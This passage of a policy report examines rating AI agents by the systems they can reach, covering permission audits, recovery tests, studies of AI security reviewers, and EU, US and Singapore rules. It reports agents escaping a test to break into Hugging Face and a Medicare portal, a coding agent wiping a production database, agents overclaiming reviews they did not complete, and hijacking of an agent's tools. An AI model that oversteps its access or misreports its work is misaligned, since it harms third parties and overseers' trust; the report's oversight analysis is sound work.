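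Finally, an assessor can put an agent in the top tier by default when nothing limits its reach. This is the sensible choice for an agent that has open internet access or publishes software that strangers install, because a low rating would rest on guesses about people the assessor cannot identify. It is expensive when many agents qualify, but it gives the company a reason to close connections that the agent doesn't need. The rating alone does not limit harm, because the agent keeps the same reach until someone restricts it.

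## Checking the estimate and keeping it current

A list of what an agent can reach may be wrong when the assessor finishes it, and it goes out of date whenever somebody changes a connected system. A reviewer therefore has to test the list against the actual systems, and the company has to know which changes require a new rating.

### Testing the list against live systems

The reviewer first exports the current permissions from each system that enforces them and compares the export with the assessor's list. If the export contains a permission that isn't on the list, the agent can reach more than the assessor thought. The list is probably out of date if it includes a permission that the export lacks.

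The comparison has to cover everything each credential allows, because an entry such as "GitHub access" may not show how much the agent can do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a user who connects an agent to GitHub, a code-hosting service, with a broad type of access token. The token gives the agent roughly 40 tools that work on any repository the user can access, and 16 of them can make changes. If a colleague later adds the user to another repository, the agent can access that one too, even though nobody has changed the agent.

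Add-ons need the same check. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills and confirmed that 6,590, nearly 10%, were over-privileged. Agents also use access they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

A second reviewer can work backwards from the most valuable systems. At the online pharmacy, the reviewer would list everything that can change the customer database, then everything that can change those systems, and so on. On a correct graph, the backward search from the database reaches the agent if and only if the forward search from the agent reaches the database. If two people draw their graphs separately and get different answers, at least one of them made a mistake.

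Trying to use a connection gives stronger evidence than an export, which shows only how someone configured it. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, both companies believed the internet connection was closed. The direct test is to log in to the agent's machine, use the agent's own credentials and try every action that should fail. The pharmacy's reviewer would try to open an outside website, send an email with the cancelled token and release a build without an engineer. A failed attempt shows only that one route was closed at that moment, so this test would not have exposed the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service.

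### Rehearsing recovery and learning from incidents

An assessor who rates an effect as reversible assumes that somebody can reverse it. To check this, the reviewer restores a backup onto a spare machine, times the work and looks for missing data. The reviewer should also test whether the agent's credentials can delete a backup, using a copy that nobody needs. The practitioner whose agent erased a production database in nine seconds could have learned from such a test that the same credential gave access to the backups. The pharmacy's reviewer has to run this test too, because the pharmacy's ratings depend on the agent being unable to reach the nightly backups.

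After an incident, the reviewer can check what percentage of the affected systems were on the earlier list. The reasons for the misses are more useful than the percentage, because each needs a different correction. For example, the reviewer would add a network test if nobody had checked a connection, but would assume a wider range of failures if the miss came from a weakness in a public website.

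A high percentage can also be misleading. An assessor could reach 100% by listing the whole internet, which would not help anyone decide what to protect. The reviewer should therefore record the length of the list along with its success rate. Even a 100% success rate with a short list is limited evidence, because an incident reveals only the paths the agent took, not the others it could have taken.

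### Asking AI systems to trace access

A large company may have thousands of accounts and data stores, so it may want to give an AI system read-only access and have it do the review. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real company's multi-account Amazon cloud. They compared two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with the Sola Security Brain, a product that inventories systems and their relationships before anyone asks a question. The researchers work for Sola Security, which makes that product.

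Each system answered the same 28 questions, such as "Rank my resources by blast radius" and "Which IAM roles can read my S3 buckets?" (IAM roles are identities that people and programs can assume, and S3 buckets are Amazon's storage folders.) An AI system proposed the questions, and a security practitioner removed unsuitable ones.

The researchers had no answer key, so they used language models to split the answers into separate claims, pool the claims from all three systems, weight each claim by its importance for security and check it. A system's coverage is the weight of its valid claims divided by the total weight of the pool. If the pool weighs 100 and a system's valid claims weigh 55, its coverage is 0.55.

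| | Sola Security Brain | Claude Code | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Astra |
| Coverage, all 28 questions | 0.549 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
| Blast radius (4 questions) | 0.600 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| Access and reachability (5 questions) | 0.474 | 0.300 | 0.274 |
| Exposure and access from other accounts (4 questions) | 0.638 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Average time per question | 194 seconds | 172 seconds | 152 seconds |

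Sola's product led on 24 questions, Claude Code led on three, and Sola tied with Codex on the remaining one. The judging models did not know which system made which claim, and the ranking was the same in three rounds of grading. The coding agents also ran on more expensive models than Sola's product. But they had only a command-line tool and a limited budget, and Goldberg and colleagues concede that agents with added security skills and connections would be stronger competitors. Because Sola chose both the comparison and the scoring method, its margin needs an independent check.

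The lead of Sola's product also depended on the type of question. When asked to rank every resource by blast radius, Sola's product scored 0.74, Claude Code 0.16 and Codex 0.11. When asked "For my riskiest role, what can it reach?", they scored 0.45, 0.42 and 0.44. Classifying one agent is more like the second question, so the product's advantage may be small there. Across all 28 questions, even Sola's product missed about 45% of the pool, and the pool leaves out anything that none of the three systems found.

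The most worrying error came when Claude Code was asked which roles could read the buckets and wrongly answered that no bucket policies existed. It had sampled 40 of about 5,000 buckets, and it disclosed this only in a separate field for caveats. 65 of the buckets had a policy that granted read access to anyone, although other settings may have blocked some of that access. Even a random sample of 40 would have missed all 65 about 59% of the time. The researchers saw both coding agents generalise from samples in this way, but did not measure how often.

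In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they gave 12 models five sets of files to review, one of which described a company's cloud infrastructure. Every set was small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either falsely claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

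A company can still use an agent to look for connections, since each one it finds is easy to confirm. Before accepting that a connection does not exist, the reviewer should check the tool log for how many items the agent examined and compare that number with the inventory total.

Two separate reviews also allow a rough estimate of how many connections both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 connections, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If the first also found 80% of all connections, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because connections that are hard for one reviewer to find tend to be hard for the other.

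### Predicting what an action will do

A reviewer who knows which websites an agent can use still has to work out what its clicks would do there. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could help. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions had significant or irreversible consequences, such as deleting an account or sending an email.

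The leading models of the time labelled less than 60% of actions correctly on average and recognised less than 60% of the high-risk ones. Training a small model on the labelled examples raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. The trained model would still miss about one high-risk action in four. Models also raised false alarms, such as treating a "Checkout" button as a purchase when it didn't place the order.

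Those models are now old, but newer ones still struggle with the same task. *SafePred* (2026), which tries to predict the later effects of an agent's actions, improved safety in its own tests. But freely available models without extra training often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict which actions in recorded runs would break safety rules. Models often scored high accuracy while missing dangerous actions, because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a model that calls everything safe is 95% accurate and misses all five. Several models also missed many more dangers when they had to predict beyond the next action.

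The researchers then let the predictions block an agent's actions. With GPT-5.6-Terra in digital office tasks, the safety score rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, while the task completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. With another model, Qwen3.5-27B, they reversed the predictions, which let dangerous actions through and blocked safe ones. The safety score rose from 85.1 with the real predictions to 90.1 with the reversed ones, but completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a good safety score does not show that the predictions were right.

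Zhao and colleagues also tested each action in a separate copy of the environment before allowing it, so they observed the result instead of predicting it. Violations still occurred later in the runs. A reviewer can use predicted results to find dangers that the assessor overlooked, but the predictions are too unreliable to justify a lower rating.

### What deployed agents do

Records of an agent's past actions can prove an estimate wrong but not right. If the pharmacy's logs show its agent using a system that is not on the list, the list is incomplete. If they show nothing unexpected, the list may still be incomplete, because the agent may have access that it has had no reason to use.

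The largest published records cover many agents at once. In an Anthropic study, Claude classified nearly a million tool calls and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. Of all the calls, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

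Anthropic looked at each call on its own and could not reconstruct sequences of calls. The pharmacy's agent can damage customer records by merging code and then starting a build, and neither call would look alarming alone. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and it left out types of action that only a few customers used, which could include some of the most dangerous.

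How people supervise an agent changes too. New users of Claude Code let it work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. But an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, which may be too late for an irreversible step. If an assessment from last year relies on a person approving every action, the reviewer should check that someone still does.

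The tools available to agents are also becoming more powerful. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Tools that change something, such as by editing files or sending email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of MCP servers that could make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026.

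A download does not show that an agent used the tool, and Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The census also excludes tools that companies build for themselves, so it gives a lower bound on what agents can do. The census is consistent with Anthropic's low share of irreversible actions, because an agent may have a payment tool for months before it makes a payment.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, even for a single agent. Suppose the pharmacy's agent has made 3,000 tool calls without doing any harm. If each call has the same independent chance p of doing harm, the chance of 3,000 harmless calls is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000, so any lower rate could still plausibly have produced the record. At 500 calls a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one harmful call every two days on average.

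The calculation also assumes that future calls will resemble past ones, which stops being true if an outsider manipulates the agent or an engineer gives it a new kind of task. It bounds how often harm occurs, but not how severe it is, so the first harmful call could still disclose 200,000 customer records.

### When to rate an agent again

The researchers behind the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* acknowledge that their method gives a static snapshot. They advise companies to repeat it when an agent's capabilities, tools, integrations, data access or deployment context change. For a rating based on reach, five events matter most:

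| Event | Why the old rating may be wrong | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can do something new or send data to new places | Engineers connect the agent to a chat service that suppliers also use |
| New credential | The agent gains everything the credential allows | The agent gets a token for ordering medicines |
| New model | The agent may find paths that the old model missed, or make different mistakes | An upgraded model is better at finding forgotten passwords |
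| New connected system | Existing paths lead further | Another team links the website to a machine that dispenses medicines |
| New downstream user | The same failure harms more people | A hospital starts using the pharmacy's records to check what its patients take |

The team that runs the agent will usually know about the first three events because it makes those changes itself. Other people can cause the last two without telling the team. They can also add tools this way, because MCP lets agents discover the tools that a server offers. If the agent's software accepts every tool it finds, the server's operator can extend the agent's reach at any time.

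A company can catch many of these changes by exporting the permissions and repeating the search every night. This will not catch a new model, because the permissions stay the same, so a person has to reconsider what kind of failure the assessor should assume. The exported permissions may also not show that a hospital reads the pharmacy's records. Regular reviews are therefore still necessary, and whoever approves a new use of a system should have to tell the teams whose agents can reach that system.

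### One added permission at the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy has cancelled the forgotten mail token and now requires an engineer to release each build. Its coding agent can reach three systems, and its rating after safeguards is low, assuming that its errors are unintentional. The engineers then consider giving it one more permission:

| Added permission | Systems it can reach | Worst remaining effect | Rating after safeguards |
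|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Damaged code or stalled builds | Low |
| Read the customer database | 4 | Customer records copied into the code repository, where other staff can read them | Moderate |
| Reinstall the previous approved release | 4 | A website outage, or the return of an old fault | Moderate |
| Release its own builds at night | 6 | Disclosed or altered customer records | High |

The last permission, which is meant for fixing urgent faults while the engineers are asleep, lets the agent bypass the engineer's check. This puts the production service, the customer database and the payment account back within the agent's reach.

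The agent's rating before safeguards stays the same because it was already high. An alert based only on that rating would miss the change, so the pharmacy has to recalculate the ratings both before and after safeguards.

An agent could also stay in too low a tier if the assessor only adds the new tool to its score. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula for banks, one more tool that makes irreversible changes adds only 2 points. If the assessor still judged the agent's impact from its job description, the agent's score would rise from 11.2 to 13.2, which is still in the lowest tier.

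The pharmacy could get much of the benefit by letting the agent reinstall only the previous approved release at night, which would keep the agent's rating after safeguards at moderate.

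## How laws and policy proposals draw the line

The pharmacy's coding agent is in a high tier because it can reach the medical records of 200,000 customers. Privacy law protects those records, but the main AI laws impose few duties based on the agent's reach. Legislators have mostly tied duties to a product's release, its intended use, or the size and resources of its developer. Government guidance comes closer to classifying agents by what they can reach, but it doesn't bind companies.

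### What triggers duties under the EU AI Act

Duties under the European Union's AI Act begin when a provider places a system or model on the market or puts a system into service. Placing a system or model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to a customer or for the provider's own use in the EU.

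The Act then sets heavier or lighter duties depending largely on what the system is for. Its high-risk classes include systems for screening job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams and running critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Software that only ranks job applicants is therefore usually high-risk. The pharmacy's agent is not, because it is intended to write code, not to alter prescriptions. The list does cover a kind of harm that a graph of connected systems can leave out, since a ranking can keep someone from getting a job without changing any other system.

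The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents. As Osogami notes, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. This threshold does not take into account what the model is connected to.

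### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a provider built and deployed only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a provider places a system or model on the market or puts it into service.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Matteo Pistillo, reads the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly. An agent that helps with both basic science and product development would not qualify, because it has two purposes. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither, so Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Under that test, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By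 analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific, but using an agent to make a company's training runs more efficient would be product-oriented.

Pistillo acknowledges that neither scale nor purpose is enough to classify every case. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but built for science, and a basic finding about how models learn may be used in a product within a year.

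According to MLex (2026), the exemption in Article 2(8) does not extend to real-world testing, but it is unclear what happens when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. This limit is the closest the Act comes to drawing a line based on what an agent can reach, because a test that deliberately uses live systems may not qualify for the exemption that covers a test in a sealed sandbox.

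### Whether the Act covers internal deployment

Pistillo argues that the Act generally covers agents that a developer uses only internally. The argument has three steps:

1. "Own use" includes a developer giving an agent to its own staff in the EU.
2. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external users.
3. When a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats the model as placed on the market.

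Both an internal agent and its model would then fall under the Act. A developer could not always avoid this by running the agent abroad, because the Act also applies when people use a system's output in the EU. Pistillo adds that it would be strange for the Act to cover internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones, as the opposite reading implies.

The argument has weak points, and Pistillo treats the question as open. Calling staff use "placing on the market" stretches the phrase's ordinary meaning. Recital 97 also exempts a model from the duties if a company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. These conditions depend partly on consequences, so an internal agent that can alter customers' records would have trouble meeting them.

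Critics of the Act think the largest incident of 2026 falls outside it. Küsters, of the think tank cep, points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, so Article 2(8) appears to exempt the test. The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers whose models are already on the market. Küsters concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the EU's AI Office. Aviation handles this better because its independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

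The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Pistillo also accepts that testing before any deployment, internal or external, is arguably exempt. The real disagreement is about agents that have started doing useful work inside a company:

- OpenAI's unreleased research model was probably exempt on either reading, unless OpenAI had already put it to work internally in the EU.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face incident, is one that OpenAI sells. Article 2(8) would not protect the test if the model was already on the EU market.
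- The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was researching medical spending, which looks more like internal use than a test. On Pistillo's reading the Act could cover it, but only if there was a link to the EU.

The European Commission has not adopted either reading. It told MLex that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

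### The Commission's first cases

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asks leading developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

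In December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

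Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this theory some support, because providers of models already on the market must manage systemic risks over a model's entire life, including development before release. The theory is harder to apply to a model that its developer never meant to release. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

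### Three US states and the Hugging Face case

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this kind of law, under which developers write and publish safety frameworks.

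SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, so it avoids the EU's problem of deciding whether internal use counts. Its weakness is in what it requires developers to report after something goes wrong.

All three laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested that definition on the Hugging Face break-in. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Only the remaining category could apply, and it has three parts that must all be true:

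| Part of the definition | Why the break-in may meet it | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to pass a test | They may only have been using every available means to finish the task |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, not attacks on a real company | The testers did ask for hacking |
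| It shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a long attack without human direction | Nothing close to mass injury or damage followed |

Arnold and Llerena consider the part about catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. Later evidence also weakened the case that there was deception. Küsters reports from an August talk, in which OpenAI staff reconstructed the incident, that concealment was not the main problem. In some of their written reasoning, the agents seem to have recognised that their actions were illegitimate, but nobody noticed this among millions of records.

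The definition is also circular, because a developer often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive, and a reporting law is supposed to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, indicates advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or reveals a failure of safety or security. An agent's entry into another company's production systems would then be reportable even if the agent did no damage.

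OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in one day after making the connection. It took 29 days to write to the Australian agency about the Medicare portal, longer than the reporting deadlines in California (15 days) and New York (72 hours). But the breach injured nobody, so probably neither state would have required OpenAI to report it.

### Three gaps in oversight of internal agents

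In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper compare the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and find three gaps.

The first is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention internal use but don't define important terms such as "extensively". The federal bill could be enforced only once a developer released a system to outsiders, however dangerous its internal use was.

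Rules also require checks at fixed times, while internal systems change continuously. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use but do not define which changes require an earlier update. The EU requires providers to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the provider decides what is material. An engineer could connect an agent to a payment system the day after a quarterly summary, and the regulator might not learn of it for three months.

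Finally, regulators know very little about internal systems. Customers, journalists and researchers notice faults in public products, but nobody outside a company sees its internal agents. New York's registration requirement identifies developers but not their internal systems. California and New York receive risk summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to verify them. By contrast, US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they begin testing.

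A rule based on reach would close the gap in scope, because an agent's credentials matter equally before and after release. It would help with continuous change only if new connections triggered a new assessment. It would give regulators more information only if someone had to show them the agent's credentials and network settings.

### Guidance that looks at reach

Singapore's framework for agents, version 1.5 of which IMDA published in May 2026, separates what makes a failure worse from what makes it more likely:

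| Makes harm more severe | Makes harm more likely |
|---|---|
| Little tolerance for error in the agent's field | More autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | More complex tasks |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| Power to change things, or a wide range of actions | An agent that an outside company supplies or runs |
| Effects that are hard to reverse | A complex system, such as several agents working together |

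External access appears in both columns. An agent that sends data to another company's service can leak the data or overload the service, and text that comes back can manipulate the agent. IMDA does not weight these factors, so two companies could use the same list and put the same agent in different tiers. But the list covers most of the features that made the pharmacy's agent dangerous, and it does not include whether the agent has been released.

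The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries wrote in May 2026 guidance that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took the actions. A company that rated the tool by its own purpose would have missed the risk created by the agent's access.

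The agencies recommend widening an agent's access in stages, separating high-risk agents from others, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the pharmacy's agent until the company cut off its path to customer records.

### The bills before the US Congress

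By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who evaluates models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Tests before internal or external deployment, under binding safety standards |
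| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act relies least on location, because it would require tests before a company deploys a model even to its own staff. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability depends on consequences, but courts apply it after the harm occurs, so nobody has to predict what the agent could reach. Liability would give developers a reason to verify a sandbox before using it, but it could not make disclosed medical records private again, and a small developer might be unable to pay for a large loss.

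Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies would have until about July 2028 to comply with those measures.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

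### Three cases under the main rules

Suppose a large AI developer tests an unreleased model in an isolated environment and also offers the public a chatbot without tools. The pharmacy runs its coding agent on a model it buys from that developer. Assume both companies operate in the EU and the three US states.

| | Unreleased model in an isolated test | Pharmacy's agent with access to production | Public chatbot without tools |
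|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably exempt under Article 2(8) | Probably covered as own use, but with few duties because coding is not a high-risk use | Covered, with duties to tell users that it is an AI and to document the model |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Duties on internal use may apply, but few incidents are reportable | No duties for the pharmacy, which does not develop frontier models | Covered by the developer's safety framework |
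| Singapore and Five Eyes guidance | Lower risk, because the agent has only sandboxed tools | High risk, because of sensitive data and irreversible effects | Mostly outside guidance written for agents |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests before deployment | Duties fall mainly on the model's developer | Government tests before release |
| Rating by reach | Potentially high before safeguards, low afterwards if the sandbox is verified and strong enough | High before safeguards | Usually low, unless wrong advice could seriously hurt readers |

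The chatbot has the least reach of the three, but every law in the table attaches clear duties to it. The pharmacy's agent can do serious harm, yet the laws require little of the pharmacy. If the AI developer ran an identical agent on its own customer database, the state laws' rules on internal use could apply, although the agent would be no more dangerous.

This gap is partly deliberate. The state laws are meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most capable models, and a pharmacy's coding agent is unlikely to cause one. A reach-based rule would therefore cover cases these laws leave out, without replacing them.

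### Rival triggers

Osogami proposes regulating agents by how long they act without a person. The best argument is that regulators cannot observe everything an agent affects, but the agent's software can count its actions. The count also remains usable as technology changes. Much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from computing done while it runs, which thresholds based on training compute do not count. Regulating that computing directly would be difficult, because many copies of an agent can work in parallel and an agent can store one run's results for use in another. But a limit on how long agents can work alone would not prevent fast damage. The coding agent that erased a production database in nine seconds would have stayed within almost any such limit.

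Capability is a better trigger for regulation when the danger is that an agent will connect itself to other systems, because that depends mostly on the model's skill. A regulator can also test a model once, instead of checking each of the thousands of companies that may connect it to different systems. Training compute is easy to measure but is a crude substitute for such tests, and Osogami notes that thresholds such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations lack a scientific basis. Even a perfect capability test would not cover the agent's tools and credentials.

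Tiers based on expected harm rank agents by the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. They would stop regulators from spending most of their effort on disasters that almost never happen. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, the same as an agent certain to waste that amount. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the first agent's expected loss is $10 million a year. Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well enough to rule out an error of that size, so a law that relied on them would reward optimistic estimates.

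Another option is to regulate the developer as a whole. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have set requirements based on the developer's size. This approach avoids arguments over when an updated model becomes a new one. It also suits the 2026 incidents, in which organisations failed to check a network or misunderstood alerts. A regulator could inspect a handful of large developers much more thoroughly than thousands of agents. But it leaves out the pharmacy, as well as any small company that gives a freely downloadable model a powerful credential.

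Companies that build the strongest models should have developer-wide duties based on model capability, and whoever connects a model to important systems should have duties based on the real-world consequences the agent can reach. A large AI developer that runs its own agents would have both sets of duties.

### What a rule based on reach must specify

The rule has to specify who carries out the assessment. The operator knows which credentials it has issued, so it should make the first list, and the model's developer should have to disclose how good the model is at finding new access. But operators pay for the safeguards that a high rating requires, so someone else should confirm ratings where the potential harm to outsiders is severe. Congress is already considering two candidates for that role, government evaluators and independent verification organisations. Arnold and Llerena warn that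 if the law requires a company to report only what its risk assessment finds, and sets no minimum for that assessment, the company gains by looking less carefully. A rule should therefore require a network test and an export of permissions along with the rating.

It also needs a default for open-ended tools such as a shell or browser. A workable version would be:

> An operator must treat an agent with an open-ended tool as able to affect every system that its machine and accounts can contact, unless the operator has verified a restriction that the agent cannot remove.

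This puts the burden of proof on the party that can close the connection. An agent with a shell and open internet access would start in the top tier, while one with a shell on an isolated machine could still get a low rating.

Last, the rule has to set when a rating expires. It should require reassessment after any change that could make the old rating wrong, such as a new credential or model, and also on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter, to catch unreported changes. To avoid a full review after every small update, the rule could require a human reviewer only if the model has changed or an automatic search finds that the reachable set has grown.

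### Objections and replies

Companies may object that they cannot obey a rule whose scope depends on an agent's reach, because experts may dispute any estimate of that reach in a way they could not dispute a release date. This objection is serious, especially for cascades, but a legislator can reduce the uncertainty by tying duties to things an inspector can check, such as write access to medical records, authority to pay out more than a set sum, or an open internet connection. The existing triggers are also uncertain. Lawyers still disagree about whether an internal test places a model on the EU market, and the state laws depend on undefined terms such as "extensively".

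An operator could try to escape a high tier by dividing one powerful agent into ten weak ones. The rule should treat connected agents as one unit and give credit for a division only if separate software enforces it. It should not ban division outright, because IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one with unrestricted access. A company could also move a risky agent to a contractor. To prevent that, the rule could hold both companies responsible for verifying the agent's access. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner Irregular verified this before the 2026 break-ins.

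The top tier could also include so many agents that its duties become a formality. One remedy is to rate types of action as well as whole agents. Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's guidance, sorts IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests fall in the lowest tier, 30% in the middle and 10% in the highest. These figures come from one company and measure how often requests occur, not how much harm they could do. Rating actions helps only if separate software stops the agent from taking high-tier actions alone. Otherwise the whole agent belongs in the top tier, and the company can move it out of that tier by removing access the agent doesn't need.

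The hardest objection is that a burdensome rule could delay the safety research that reveals dangers. Researchers have to test dangerous abilities, often with filters switched off. Small academic groups would suffer most because they cannot afford outside assessors. The EU's exemptions exist partly to protect research, and Pistillo's comparison with chemicals law suggests how to keep that protection. That law, REACH, considers whether work takes place under controlled conditions, and a rule based on an agent's reach can apply the same test to a sandbox. A small model in a verified, isolated environment would need little more than a record of the check. A hacking test with open internet access would need live monitoring and a plan for warning victims.

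Such a rule would make some valuable experiments slower and more expensive, particularly those that need the real internet. Regulators could reduce the delay and expense by approving standard sandboxes that many laboratories share. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and send a short notice first if a full report would interfere with containing an incident. Some burden would remain, but one reason to accept it is that the companies and public bodies that agents attacked in 2026 had never agreed to take part in the research.
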